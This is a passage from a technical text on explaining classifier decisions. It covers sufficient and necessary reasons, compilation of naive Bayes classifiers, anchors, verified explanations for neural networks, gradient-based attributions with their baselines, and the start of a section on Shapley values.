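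### Why every reason of one kind meets every reason of the other

Each of the three sufficient reasons shares at least one fact with each of the five necessary reasons. Reversing every fact in a necessary reason changes the decision. If a sufficient reason had no fact in common with it, the reversal would leave that sufficient reason intact, and the decision would have to stay the same, which is a contradiction.

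*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result, building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosis in the 1980s. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one fact with every necessary reason, and the same holds with "sufficient" and "necessary" swapped. FE, for example, shares a fact with four of the five necessary reasons but not with WG, so it isn't sufficient.

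A program that has found all the reasons of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without querying the classifier again. As *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, it also follows that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some necessary reason. A feature that appears in neither kind played no part in the decision.

A decision can have far more sufficient reasons than necessary ones. Darwiche and Ji show that if the classifier is a decision tree, which applies one test after another until it reaches a decision, a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has endings with a different outcome. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a fast method for finding all the necessary reasons, while *On the Complexity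 of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) presents evidence that listing all the sufficient ones is hard even for a tree.

### From probabilities to a decision diagram

A sufficient reason is a guarantee about every possible case, and checking them all one by one soon becomes impractical. Shih and colleagues avoid this by first compiling the classifier, which means converting it into a diagram that makes the same decisions without using probabilities. For the admissions classifier, with the features in the order W, G, F, E, the steps are:

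1. Fix work experience. Each answer leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier over the other three features, with a new starting probability.
2. Fix the grades. Applicants with both work experience and grades get in whatever else is true, and applicants with neither are out, so those two branches end here.
3. Compare the two branches that remain. With work experience but no grades, the probability of admission is 12.2%, and with grades but no work experience it is 14.4%. Although the probabilities differ, both sub-classifiers admit the applicant only if this is a first application and the applicant passed the exam. They always decide alike, so the program merges them.
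4. Fix the first application and then the exam, once for the merged branch.

The resulting diagram has five questions, compared with fifteen in a tree without early endings or merging. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes/no features, the diagram's size grows at worst roughly as 2^(n/2), but it is often much smaller in practice.

Darwiche and Ji give a rule for reading the complete reason off such a diagram, starting from the bottom. At each question, the applicant's answer leads down one branch. The reason at that question is

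(reason on the branch taken) and (the applicant's answer, or the reason on the other branch)

An ending with the applicant's own decision counts as true, and an ending with the opposite decision as false. For the applicant with all four features, the exam question gives E and the first-application question gives "F and E". The grades question gives "G or FE" on the side with work experience and "FEG" on the side without. At the top, the complete reason is

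(G or FE) and (W or FEG)

Multiplying this out gives the sufficient reasons WG, WFE and FEG. Rewriting the same expression as "or" conditions joined by "and" gives the five necessary reasons: (G or F), (G or E), (W or F), (W or E) and (W or G).

### The cost of compiling

Shih and colleagues prove that compiling is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their proof starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build a naive Bayes classifier with one feature per number and even starting odds, where a "yes" adds the number to the log-odds and a "no" subtracts it. Every case has a mirror image with the opposite total, and a total of zero corresponds to an equal split. Exactly half the cases therefore score above zero if no equal split exists, and fewer than half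 do if one exists. Counting these cases in a compiled diagram is quick, so a quick way of compiling would also solve the splitting problem quickly.

Finding one sufficient reason for a naive Bayes classifier is much easier, because compiling can be skipped altogether. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, start from the worst case. If the applicant with all four features lost all of them, the log-odds would be −8.68. Keeping a feature recovers the difference between its "yes" and "no" terms:

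| Feature kept | Log-odds recovered |
|---|---|
| G | 5.57 |
| W | 5.38 |
| F | 2.23 |
| E | 1.33 |

The method keeps features in order, starting with the largest difference, until the total reaches the threshold. G alone is not enough, but G and W together recover 10.94, so WG is a shortest sufficient reason. After sorting the features, the method needs only a single pass through the list.

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets. With the features recoded as yes/no, the compiler based on the work of Shih and colleagues handled 9 of the classifiers within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The direct method took at most 12 seconds to list a million sufficient reasons for one case. It found an average of 29,207.5 per case, with the count capped at a million. A person could read only a tiny fraction of these, and choosing which ones to show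 requires another criterion, such as length.

### Sixteen votes in Congress

Shih and colleagues tried their method on voting records from the US House of Representatives. They trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict a member's party from 16 votes. It was 91.0% accurate, and they compiled it into a diagram of 630 nodes. For one member, whom the classifier correctly identified as a Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons.

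The two shortest sufficient reasons contained nine votes each. One consisted of four yes votes, including those on aid to El Salvador and on crime, and five no votes, including those on the budget resolution and the MX missile. With those nine votes fixed, the other seven could have gone either way without changing the prediction. Across all its possible decisions, this classifier has 506 different sufficient reasons, ranging from 9 to 13 votes.

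A reason with nine parts is hard to take in and leaves out fewer than half the facts. Shih and colleagues also propose a shorter kind, the minimum-cardinality explanation, which keeps a member's no votes as they are and finds the smallest number of yes votes that would preserve the prediction. Of this member's seven yes votes, the three on a freeze on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, and crime were enough. The explanation is shorter because it holds all nine no votes fixed without listing them, so it doesn't show whether they mattered.

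### Larger Bayesian networks

Features in a general Bayesian network can depend on one another through unobserved variables, which makes the classifier harder to compile. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, speed up compilation by settling cases early. Their algorithm divides the features into groups connected only through a few unobserved variables. After fixing the values in one group, it checks whether one class is ahead of another for every combination of values of the connecting variables. If so, the remaining features cannot reverse that order, and the algorithm may be able to stop without examining them.

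They compared the new algorithm with the earlier one on 554 problems from five networks of 54 to 223 variables, with a limit of four hours per problem. The new algorithm solved 492 and the earlier one 166. On a network called andes, with 22 features, the time for one target variable fell from 24,374 seconds to 30. The resulting circuit, a logical formula drawn as a graph, has 2,453 nodes and describes 1,719,892 cases. The gain was smaller for another target on the same network, where the time fell from 26,614 seconds to 1,936.

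The algorithm also accepts more than two classes, but all 554 test problems had only two. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the extension on a small network with three types of disease and 18 possible patients. One patient has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier chooses type 2. High blood pressure and either one of the other findings are enough for that decision. With three classes, the patient can also ask "why not type 0?". One answer is that the classifier would have chosen type 0 if the patient's heart rate had been low and their blood pressure had not been high. How well the method scales to large problems with many classes remains to be shown.

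### Cases that never occur

A sufficient reason must settle the decision for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that no real case has. This can make reasons longer than they need to be.

In the earlier database with two copies of each applicant's grade record, the naive Bayes classifier treats both copies as evidence. For any real applicant, work experience and a "yes" on the first copy would guarantee admission, since the second copy would also be "yes". But these two facts no longer form a sufficient reason, because the definition also requires them to guarantee admission for an imaginary applicant whose copies disagree, who is applying again and who failed the exam. The classifier would give that applicant a probability of about 0.24 and reject them. A sufficient reason therefore needs a third fact, such as passing the exam, even though the two copies never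 disagree for a real applicant.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for corrupted data would want to know that the classifier mishandles inconsistent records. An applicant has no use for a warning about people who could not exist, and would probably prefer the shorter explanation.

### Anchors and the same-decision probability

One remedy is to replace the guarantee with a high probability. An anchor, as Shih and colleagues describe the idea, is a set of facts that makes the same decision highly likely however the missing features are filled in, according to some distribution. They connect it to the same-decision probability. If z is the set of known facts, then

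same-decision probability = the sum, over every way u of filling in the other features, of P(u | z) × (1 if the decision stays the same, 0 if it changes)

A sufficient reason has a same-decision probability of 1, and a good anchor should come close. For the applicant with all four features, the admissions classifier's own probabilities give:

| Facts known | Probability that admission stands |
|---|---|
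| G | 79.5% |
| W | 81.4% |
| F and E | 83.9% |
| W and F | 93.4% |
| W and G | 100% |

If 80% is an acceptable threshold, work experience alone could explain the admission. But if every missing answer were chosen by a coin toss instead, the figure for work experience would fall from 81.4% to 62.5%. An anchor's reliability therefore depends on the distribution of the missing answers as well as the classifier, and an explanation that gives only a percentage leaves out which distribution was used.

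A realistic distribution solves the problem of the copied grades. If the two records always agree, the imaginary applicant has probability zero, and work experience plus one record again has a same-decision probability of 1. But the distribution is hard to know, especially when there are many features that depend on one another. Calculating the same-decision probability exactly is also NP-hard, even for a naive Bayes classifier.

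*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) develops a similar relaxation and shows that the duality still holds in a probabilistic form. In this form, the counterparts of necessary reasons are sets of features that, if changed, would change the class with a probability above a chosen threshold.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the output of Anchor, a program that searches for anchors, with complete lists of sufficient reasons for naive Bayes classifiers on two datasets. They checked whether each anchor's features were among the most frequent in the lists. Usually many were, but in more than 2,000 cases none were. They take this as a sign that those anchors are less trustworthy. That goes a little far, because a feature can belong to a sufficient reason without appearing in many others, and they describe the measure itself as heuristic.

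### Neural networks and ensembles of trees

For neural networks, researchers have mostly weakened the guarantee differently, by limiting how much the other features may change. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains an image classification by identifying a set of pixels. If those pixels stay the same and every other pixel changes by no more than a small fixed amount, the classification is certain to stay the same. The guarantee covers only images close to the original, so larger changes to the other pixels might change the classification.

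Checking even this limited guarantee takes a lot of computation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, an earlier program, runs a verifier separately for each feature. A verifier is software that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the output. Releasing many pixels at once would be faster, but separate checks don't prove that the pixels can be released together. In the admissions example, the applicant with all four features can lose either work experience or grades and still get in, but not if they lose both.

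FAME calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead. It then releases a batch of pixels whose combined effect cannot eliminate that lead, recalculates the limits and repeats. The limits can overestimate the pixels' effects, so FAME may keep some pixels it could have released. A final run of VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, can remove them.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, while a convolutional network applies small filters across the image. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time to find one.

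| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster on every network. Boumazouza and colleagues say its explanations are consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected network for traffic signs. The digit images have 784 pixels, so even the smallest average explanation, at 114 pixels, covers about a seventh of the image. A list of that many pixels is long to read as a reason, though a person could look at them as a picture.

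Explaining larger networks is still slow. Boumazouza and colleagues report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on small colour photographs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that explaining one image takes around an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when they were trained to be easier to verify. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also reports handling much larger models than earlier methods could, but says that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

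Some tree-based classifiers are harder to explain than others. For a single decision tree, Darwiche and Ji's rule produces the complete reason for a decision in one pass. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, and Boumazouza and colleagues note that finding even one sufficient reason for its decision is computationally hard. Programs usually translate the forest into a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. They can also calculate reasons on a simpler model that imitates the original, but those reasons may not be enough to settle the original model's decision.

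## Attribution by gradients and the choice of a baseline

A sufficient reason lists facts without showing how much each one mattered. For an image classifier, the list can contain hundreds of pixels. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one output of the model. When the features are pixels, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap, called an attribution map.

Most attribution methods divide up a difference. They compare the case with a baseline, which is another case or a set of cases, and give each feature part of the gap between the two outputs. If f is the model's output, x the case and b the baseline, an attribution is complete when

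sum of the shares = f(x) − f(b)

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe completeness as the closest thing the field has to a common target. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but both that sum and how it is divided among the features depend on the baseline.

### One rejected applicant, four baselines

In the admissions classifier, the log-odds of admission are a sum with one term per feature, so a feature's share is the applicant's term minus the baseline's. The table compares the rejected applicant, whose log-odds are −1.07, with four baselines.

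| | "Yes" on all four | "No" on all four | Average applicant | No facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience: yes | 0 | +5.38 | +3.45 | +2.26 |
| First application: yes | 0 | +2.23 | +1.45 | +1.25 |
| Exam pass: no | −1.33 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Expected grades: no | −5.57 | 0 | −2.05 | −3.39 |
| Sum of shares | −6.90 | +7.61 | +2.56 | −0.22 |
| Log-odds of the baseline | +5.82 | −8.68 | −3.63 | −0.85 |

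Every column is complete, apart from small rounding differences, and every number in it is correct. The first column accounts for the gap between this applicant and one with a perfect record, and most of that gap comes from the grades. The second accounts for this applicant's lead over an applicant with no qualifications.

In the third column, the baseline is the average log-odds of all applicants, calculated from the classifier's probabilities. The rejected applicant scores above this average but below zero, the threshold for acceptance. The last column contains the weights of evidence, whose baseline is the prior log-odds, which represents a state of knowledge rather than a person.

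If a university sent the applicant only the second column, the letter would be accurate, but it would list two points in the applicant's favour and show a share of zero for the missing grades, even though the applicant would have been admitted with them. The recipient of an attribution needs to know the baseline to interpret the numbers.

### Gradients and saturation

The output of a neural network is not usually a plain sum, so it has no separate terms to subtract. The oldest methods use the gradient instead. For each feature i, the gradient contains the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates, so the method needs little computation even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

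With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the gradient of the admissions log-odds is 5.38 for work experience, 2.23 for a first application, 1.33 for the exam and 5.57 for the grades. These numbers are the same for every applicant. They measure the model's sensitivity to each feature, not what a particular applicant's answers contributed.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

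share of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the rejected applicant this gives +5.38, +2.23, 0 and 0, which are the values in the "no on all four" column of the table. The formula shows no baseline, but multiplying by xᵢ amounts to a comparison with zero, so anyone who uses it has chosen zero as the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

Both methods can also miss a feature that matters. Take a model with one input:

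f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A credit score based only on savings, x, might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. This correctly shows that a small change in savings would not affect the score. But zero makes no sense as the share of the score due to savings, because savings are the only input and raised the score from 0 to 1.

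Researchers call this saturation. It can occur even where the function isn't completely flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output is 0.993 higher at x = 1 than at x = 0, though the gradient at x = 1 has shrunk to 0.034.

### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy in 2017. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travels:

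IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b), dα

In the savings example, with a baseline of 0, the line consists of the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With a baseline of 1, the share would be 0, because the score is the same at both ends of the line.

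Integrated gradients is complete because of the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(b), and each feature's part of the integral is its attribution.

A program approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a number of points, typically 20 to 300. If the computed shares do not add up to the difference between the two outputs, as completeness requires, the program needs more points.

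### Propagation, Grad-CAM and occlusion

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's output and passes it backwards one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a unit is the unit's relevance, which a rule then divides among the unit's inputs. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed:

share of input i = relevance of the unit × (xᵢwᵢ) / (sum of xw over all inputs)

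Here wᵢ is the weight on input i. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −2. Their contributions are 6 and −2, which add up to 4. If a relevance of 10 reaches the unit, the first input gets 10 × 6/4 = 15 and the second gets 10 × (−2)/4 = −5. The two shares add up to 10, so the unit passes all of its relevance to its inputs.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the same relevance of 10 would produce shares of 600 and −590. A variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. If that constant is 0.1, the shares fall to 300 and −295, but they add up to only 5, so half of the relevance is lost.

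LRP can give the same result as a gradient method, even though its procedure looks very different. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive totals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If all the units are ReLUs without constant terms, the basic LRP rule gives exactly the same shares as gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives these shares. This is because doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input. Since the three methods must agree on such a network, their agreement is not independent confirmation of the shares.

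Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer contains a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which records where some learned pattern appears. If A_k(p) is the value of channel k at position p, Grad-CAM computes

weight of channel k = average over all positions p of ∂f/∂A_k(p)

map at position p = max(0, sum over k of weight × A_k(p))

The program then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The result is smooth and easy to look at, but it does not divide the whole output among the pixels. Taking the maximum with zero removes any region that counted against the class. Averaging the gradients can also remove a whole channel from the map, because a pattern that raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right has an average gradient of zero. HiResCAM, a later version, avoids this by multiplying each value by the gradient at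 its own position.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a patch across an image and recorded how much the output changed at each position:

share of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

The same procedure works on the rejected applicant, this time with the probability of admission as the output and replacement values taken from the perfect record. Replacing the failed exam with a pass raises the probability from 0.255 to 0.564, so the exam's share is −0.309. Replacing the missing grades raises it to 0.989, so their share is −0.734. The two shares add up to −1.043, but the actual gap is −0.742, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

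Occlusion overcounts here because either change alone produces much of the improvement. Integrated gradients divides the same gap into −0.143 for the exam and −0.599 for the grades, which add up to the whole gap. To do so, it has to evaluate the classifier for applicants with half an exam pass and half the expected grades. The log-odds formula is defined for such values, but no such applicants exist.

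### Which axioms a user needs

Supporters of integrated gradients defend it with axioms, general conditions that they think any attribution should satisfy.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the case and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero share |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function ignores gets a share of zero |
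| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The shares add up to f(x) − f(b) |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares |
| Symmetry | Two features that the function treats alike, with equal values in the case and in the baseline, get equal shares |

Almost any user needs a method that satisfies both sensitivity axioms. If the classifier ignores hometowns, the method should give an applicant's hometown no share, because an applicant who sees one will suspect discrimination. LRP can violate this axiom, sensitivity (b), under some of its rules. The raw gradient violates sensitivity (a) in the savings example. Sensitivity (a) is weaker than it may seem, though, since it applies only when the case and the baseline differ in a single feature, and two photographs differ in nearly all of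 them.

Implementation invariance requires identical explanations for systems that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. Rago and colleagues objected to giving such systems the same explanation. The axiom suits a person who cares about the classifier's behaviour, such as the refused applicant, but an engineer who wants to know how one particular network reaches its outputs may want explanations that reflect the internal differences.

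Completeness matters when people use attributions as amounts, for instance to state how much of a credit score came from savings, but much less when they use a heatmap only to find the brightest region. An attribution can also be complete but uninformative, for example if it assigns the entire difference in output to the top left pixel of every image.

Linearity helps an engineer whose model averages the scores of several other models, because the engineer can explain each of those models separately and average the attributions. Few people outside the engineering team would notice if a method lacked this property.

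Symmetry determines how to divide credit that belongs to several features jointly. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, with a case of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 only because both features change. Integrated gradients gives each a share of 1/2. A path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ would give x₁ nothing and x₂ everything, just as the weight of a medical finding depends on which finding came first. Both divisions are complete, since the shares add up to the change in output. The equal split is a convention that does not follow from the function itself, though it seems fair when two features have interchangeable roles.

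Several papers prove that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying some list of axioms. Sarpong and Commey caution that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the uniqueness result depends on those assumptions. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, and the table for the rejected applicant shows how much the attributions depend on it.

### Black, grey and blurred baselines

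For images, many programs use a black image as the baseline, because its pixel values are all zero. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − bᵢ, so a black pixel gets a share of exactly zero. In a photograph of a black cat, the blackest parts of the fur would get no share, however heavily the classifier relied on them. Nearly black pixels tend to get small shares for the same reason. A reader who sees a dark gap over the cat in the heatmap might conclude that the network did not use that part of the image.

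Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images. The alternatives also miss parts of an image. The average of all the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a uniform grey, so with that average as the baseline, any pixel of the same grey gets no share. Another alternative is a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the general colours but loses the detail. Blurring hardly changes an area of clear sky, so the sky gets almost no share, and the map emphasises edges and texture.

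Another option, called expected gradients, samples many baselines from the training images and averages the results, so no colour is automatically excluded. This takes more computation, and the answer is harder to put into words because it averages comparisons with many unrelated photographs.

The choice of baseline can change the maps greatly. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee showing that, for the same model and image, a black baseline and an average baseline can produce shares with opposite signs for most features, so the same area could count for the class in one map and against it in the other.

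The choice of path raises a similar problem. The straight path from a black baseline to a photograph passes through increasingly bright copies of the photograph, and a network trained on ordinary pictures may respond to very dim copies in ways that have little to do with how it classifies the original. Researchers have tried paths that go from a blurred image to a sharp one, and paths whose direction at each step depends on the model's gradients at that point. Any path between the same two images gives the same total attribution, by the argument that proves completeness, but how that total is divided among the pixels can change.

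Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when a researcher fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. That seems right as a rule for researchers, but readers who see only the heatmap cannot tell which baseline the program compared the image with.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap can show where the important pixels in an image are. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) separates such explanations, which divide an image into regions, from semantic ones, which break a category down into concepts that people can name. If a map highlights a bird's head, the classifier may have responded to the shape of the beak, the colour of the feathers or the texture of the background just behind them. The map doesn't show which, because all three are in the same place. The viewer supplies the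 concept, often without realising it, and may choose the one an ornithologist would use.

A heatmap also leaves out how the places combine. Compare two models of two features:

- f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂
- g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

For the case (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a share of 1/2 in both f and g, so the two maps are identical. But setting one feature to zero reduces f from 1 to 0 and g only from 1 to 1/2. If the features were two regions of an X-ray, f would require abnormalities in both regions, while g would count each one separately. A doctor could not tell from the map which of these rules the model used. Some methods give shares to pairs of features, but an image with thousands of pixels has millions of pairs, which no single heatmap can display.

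Turning the calculated values into a picture loses some information. Many programs draw absolute values, so evidence for a class and evidence against it get the same colour. Others clip the largest values, smooth the map or add up the shares within segments of the image. These steps can make a map easier to read, but can also make two maps of the same numbers look different.

### The choices that methods share

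Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, print the maps that nine popular methods produce for one photograph of a bird, and the maps differ noticeably. Their survey looks for common structure behind such differences. One result covers 14 methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and occlusion. All of them can be written in the form

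share of feature i = a weighted sum of the effects of single features + a weighted sum of the effects of features acting together

The methods differ in the weights they give to individual and joint effects. Suppose the product x₁ × x₂ equals 1 and the baseline is zero. Neither feature has an effect alone, and their joint effect is 1. Occlusion gives each feature the whole joint effect, a share of 1. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders, divides the joint effect equally, so each share is ½. A second result shows that 26 methods can each be described as a way of removing features and summarising how the output responds.

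Deng and colleagues report that integrated gradients and Shapley values meet formal principles for allocating these effects, while occlusion, Grad-CAM, gradient times input and the common forms of LRP do not. They also suggest that a method is more likely to be sound if it fits many of the unifying frameworks, and the Shapley value fits the most, five of seven. This is rather weak evidence, because a formula that fits five frameworks may be mathematically central and still use a baseline that is useless to the person asking. Deng and colleagues themselves say that fitting many frameworks does not guarantee faithfulness in practice.

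The two surveys disagree about what conflicting maps mean. Deng and colleagues infer that some of the methods must be unfaithful, on the assumption that only one attribution can be truly faithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption. In their taxonomy, an attribution depends on up to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the case
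- how to generate altered versions of the case
- which quantity to conserve when passing relevance through the network

They hold that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods make the same choices. The admissions classifier supports this view. Its one decision has four different complete attributions, and no hidden fact about the model makes one column true and the others false. Some attributions are still wrong, however, such as the zero for savings when the question is what produced the score.

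Before reporting a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and measuring the numerical error in each. The choice of output is easy to overlook. An image classifier's probability for "cat" can rise because its score for "dog" fell, even if its score for "cat" stayed the same. Only an attribution for the probability would reflect that change.

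Their checklist for published studies has ten items in three groups:

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map displays it; the baseline |
| The method | What absence means or how the program alters cases; the path or sampling plan; which axioms hold; the size of the approximation error |
| The evidence | The result of a sanity check; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

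The technical part can be short. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples specifies integrated gradients on the score for the predicted class, with single pixels as features, a blurred baseline and 200 points along a straight line, which keeps the numerical error below 1%. Their checklist is a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard. It would let another researcher reproduce a map and see what it compares, but it would not help a hospital or a bank decide which comparison its patients or customers need.

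### Maps for vision transformers

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use attention to pass information between them. Sarpong and Commey name two methods as standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention weights with a term for the information that a patch carries forward unchanged, then multiplies the results across successive layers. Because it never uses the score for a class, it produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat", even if both animals are in the picture. The other method adapts relevance propagation to attention layers and starts from the score of one class, so it can distinguish the two animals.

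*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer methods. LeGrad uses the gradient of the output with respect to the attention scores. ViT-CX and TIS are closer to occlusion. ViT-CX measures the effect of individual patches on the output, and TIS removes groups of patches, which is possible because a transformer can process an incomplete set. Removing patches this way needs no black or grey filling, but the input is still unlike the complete images the network normally sees.

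Methods that work on patches usually produce coarse maps. In ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, so 256 neighbouring pixels share one value until the program smooths the map. The boundary between a cat and a sofa can run through a patch.

To get finer maps, Schinagl and colleagues train a second network that assigns a value to every pixel of an image in one step. Training removes parts of the image in the order that the second network ranks them, or adds them to a blank image in that order, and rewards rankings that change the classifier's output quickly. The resulting maps follow the outlines of objects closely, which makes them more plausible, but the classifier may not have used those outlines. The training also optimises two scores commonly used to compare attribution methods, so good results on those scores are weaker evidence for this method than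 for one that wasn't trained on them.

Using the second network still requires a baseline, because the program has to replace the missing parts with something. Schinagl and colleagues mention black, an average colour and a blurred copy as possible replacements. Networks trained with different replacements may learn to rank the pixels differently.

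## Shapley values and features that depend on one another

For the patient with chest symptoms, the weight of each finding depended on which finding came first. Averaging the weights over the two orders gives the abnormal X-ray +2.89 for lung cancer and the negative tuberculosis test +0.09, which still add up to +2.98.

These averages are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players, and researchers now use them to divide a model's output among its features.

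### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game has n players and a value function v, which states the payoff v(S) that each set of players S could obtain without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orderings of the players in which exactly the players in S come before i. The second is the value player i adds by joining S. When the game is a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

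Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole payoff |
| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any set gets zero |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same amount to every set get equal shares |
| Additivity | If a game's payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in two other games, so are its shares |

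Efficiency is the same property as completeness. All four properties are needed to make the division unique. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that dropping any one of the last three allows other divisions.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the formula to predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Rozenfeld attributes its popularity partly to a fast approximation that works with any model and partly to free software. SHAP usually divides the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output among the features.

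The axioms apply to v, which is easy to confuse with the model itself. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. Suppose the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. When both are 2, their shares are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model gives them equal weight. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this a flaw, because the second feature's rarer value is further from its average and so explains more of why the output is above average.

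### Dividing a decision, a probability or the log-odds

The rejected applicant's work experience and first application match the baseline, which is again the perfect record, so they get zero. The exam and the grades account for the whole gap, and their shares depend on which output is being explained.

| Facts taken from the applicant | Decision (1 = admit) | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
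| Neither | 1 | 0.997 | +5.82 |
| Failed exam only | 1 | 0.989 | +4.50 |
| Missing grades only | 1 | 0.564 | +0.26 |
| Both | 0 | 0.255 | −1.07 |
| **Shapley value of the exam** | −0.5 | −0.159 | −1.33 |
| **Shapley value of the grades** | −0.5 | −0.583 | −5.57 |

The decision changes from admission to rejection only when the second fact is added, whichever fact that is, so averaging over both orders gives each fact half of the change. In log-odds, each fact contributes the same amount in either order, and the grades contribute about four times as much as the exam. The university would have to say whether the shares it reports are of the decision or of the log-odds.

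### What the model outputs when a feature is missing

A classifier normally needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what v(S) means when some are missing. A single baseline fills the gaps with fixed values. SHAP averages over many possible values instead, and researchers use two main kinds of average:

- The interventional value keeps the known features fixed and draws the missing ones from their own distribution, whatever the known features are.
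- The conditional value draws the missing features from their distribution among cases that share the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | the known features].

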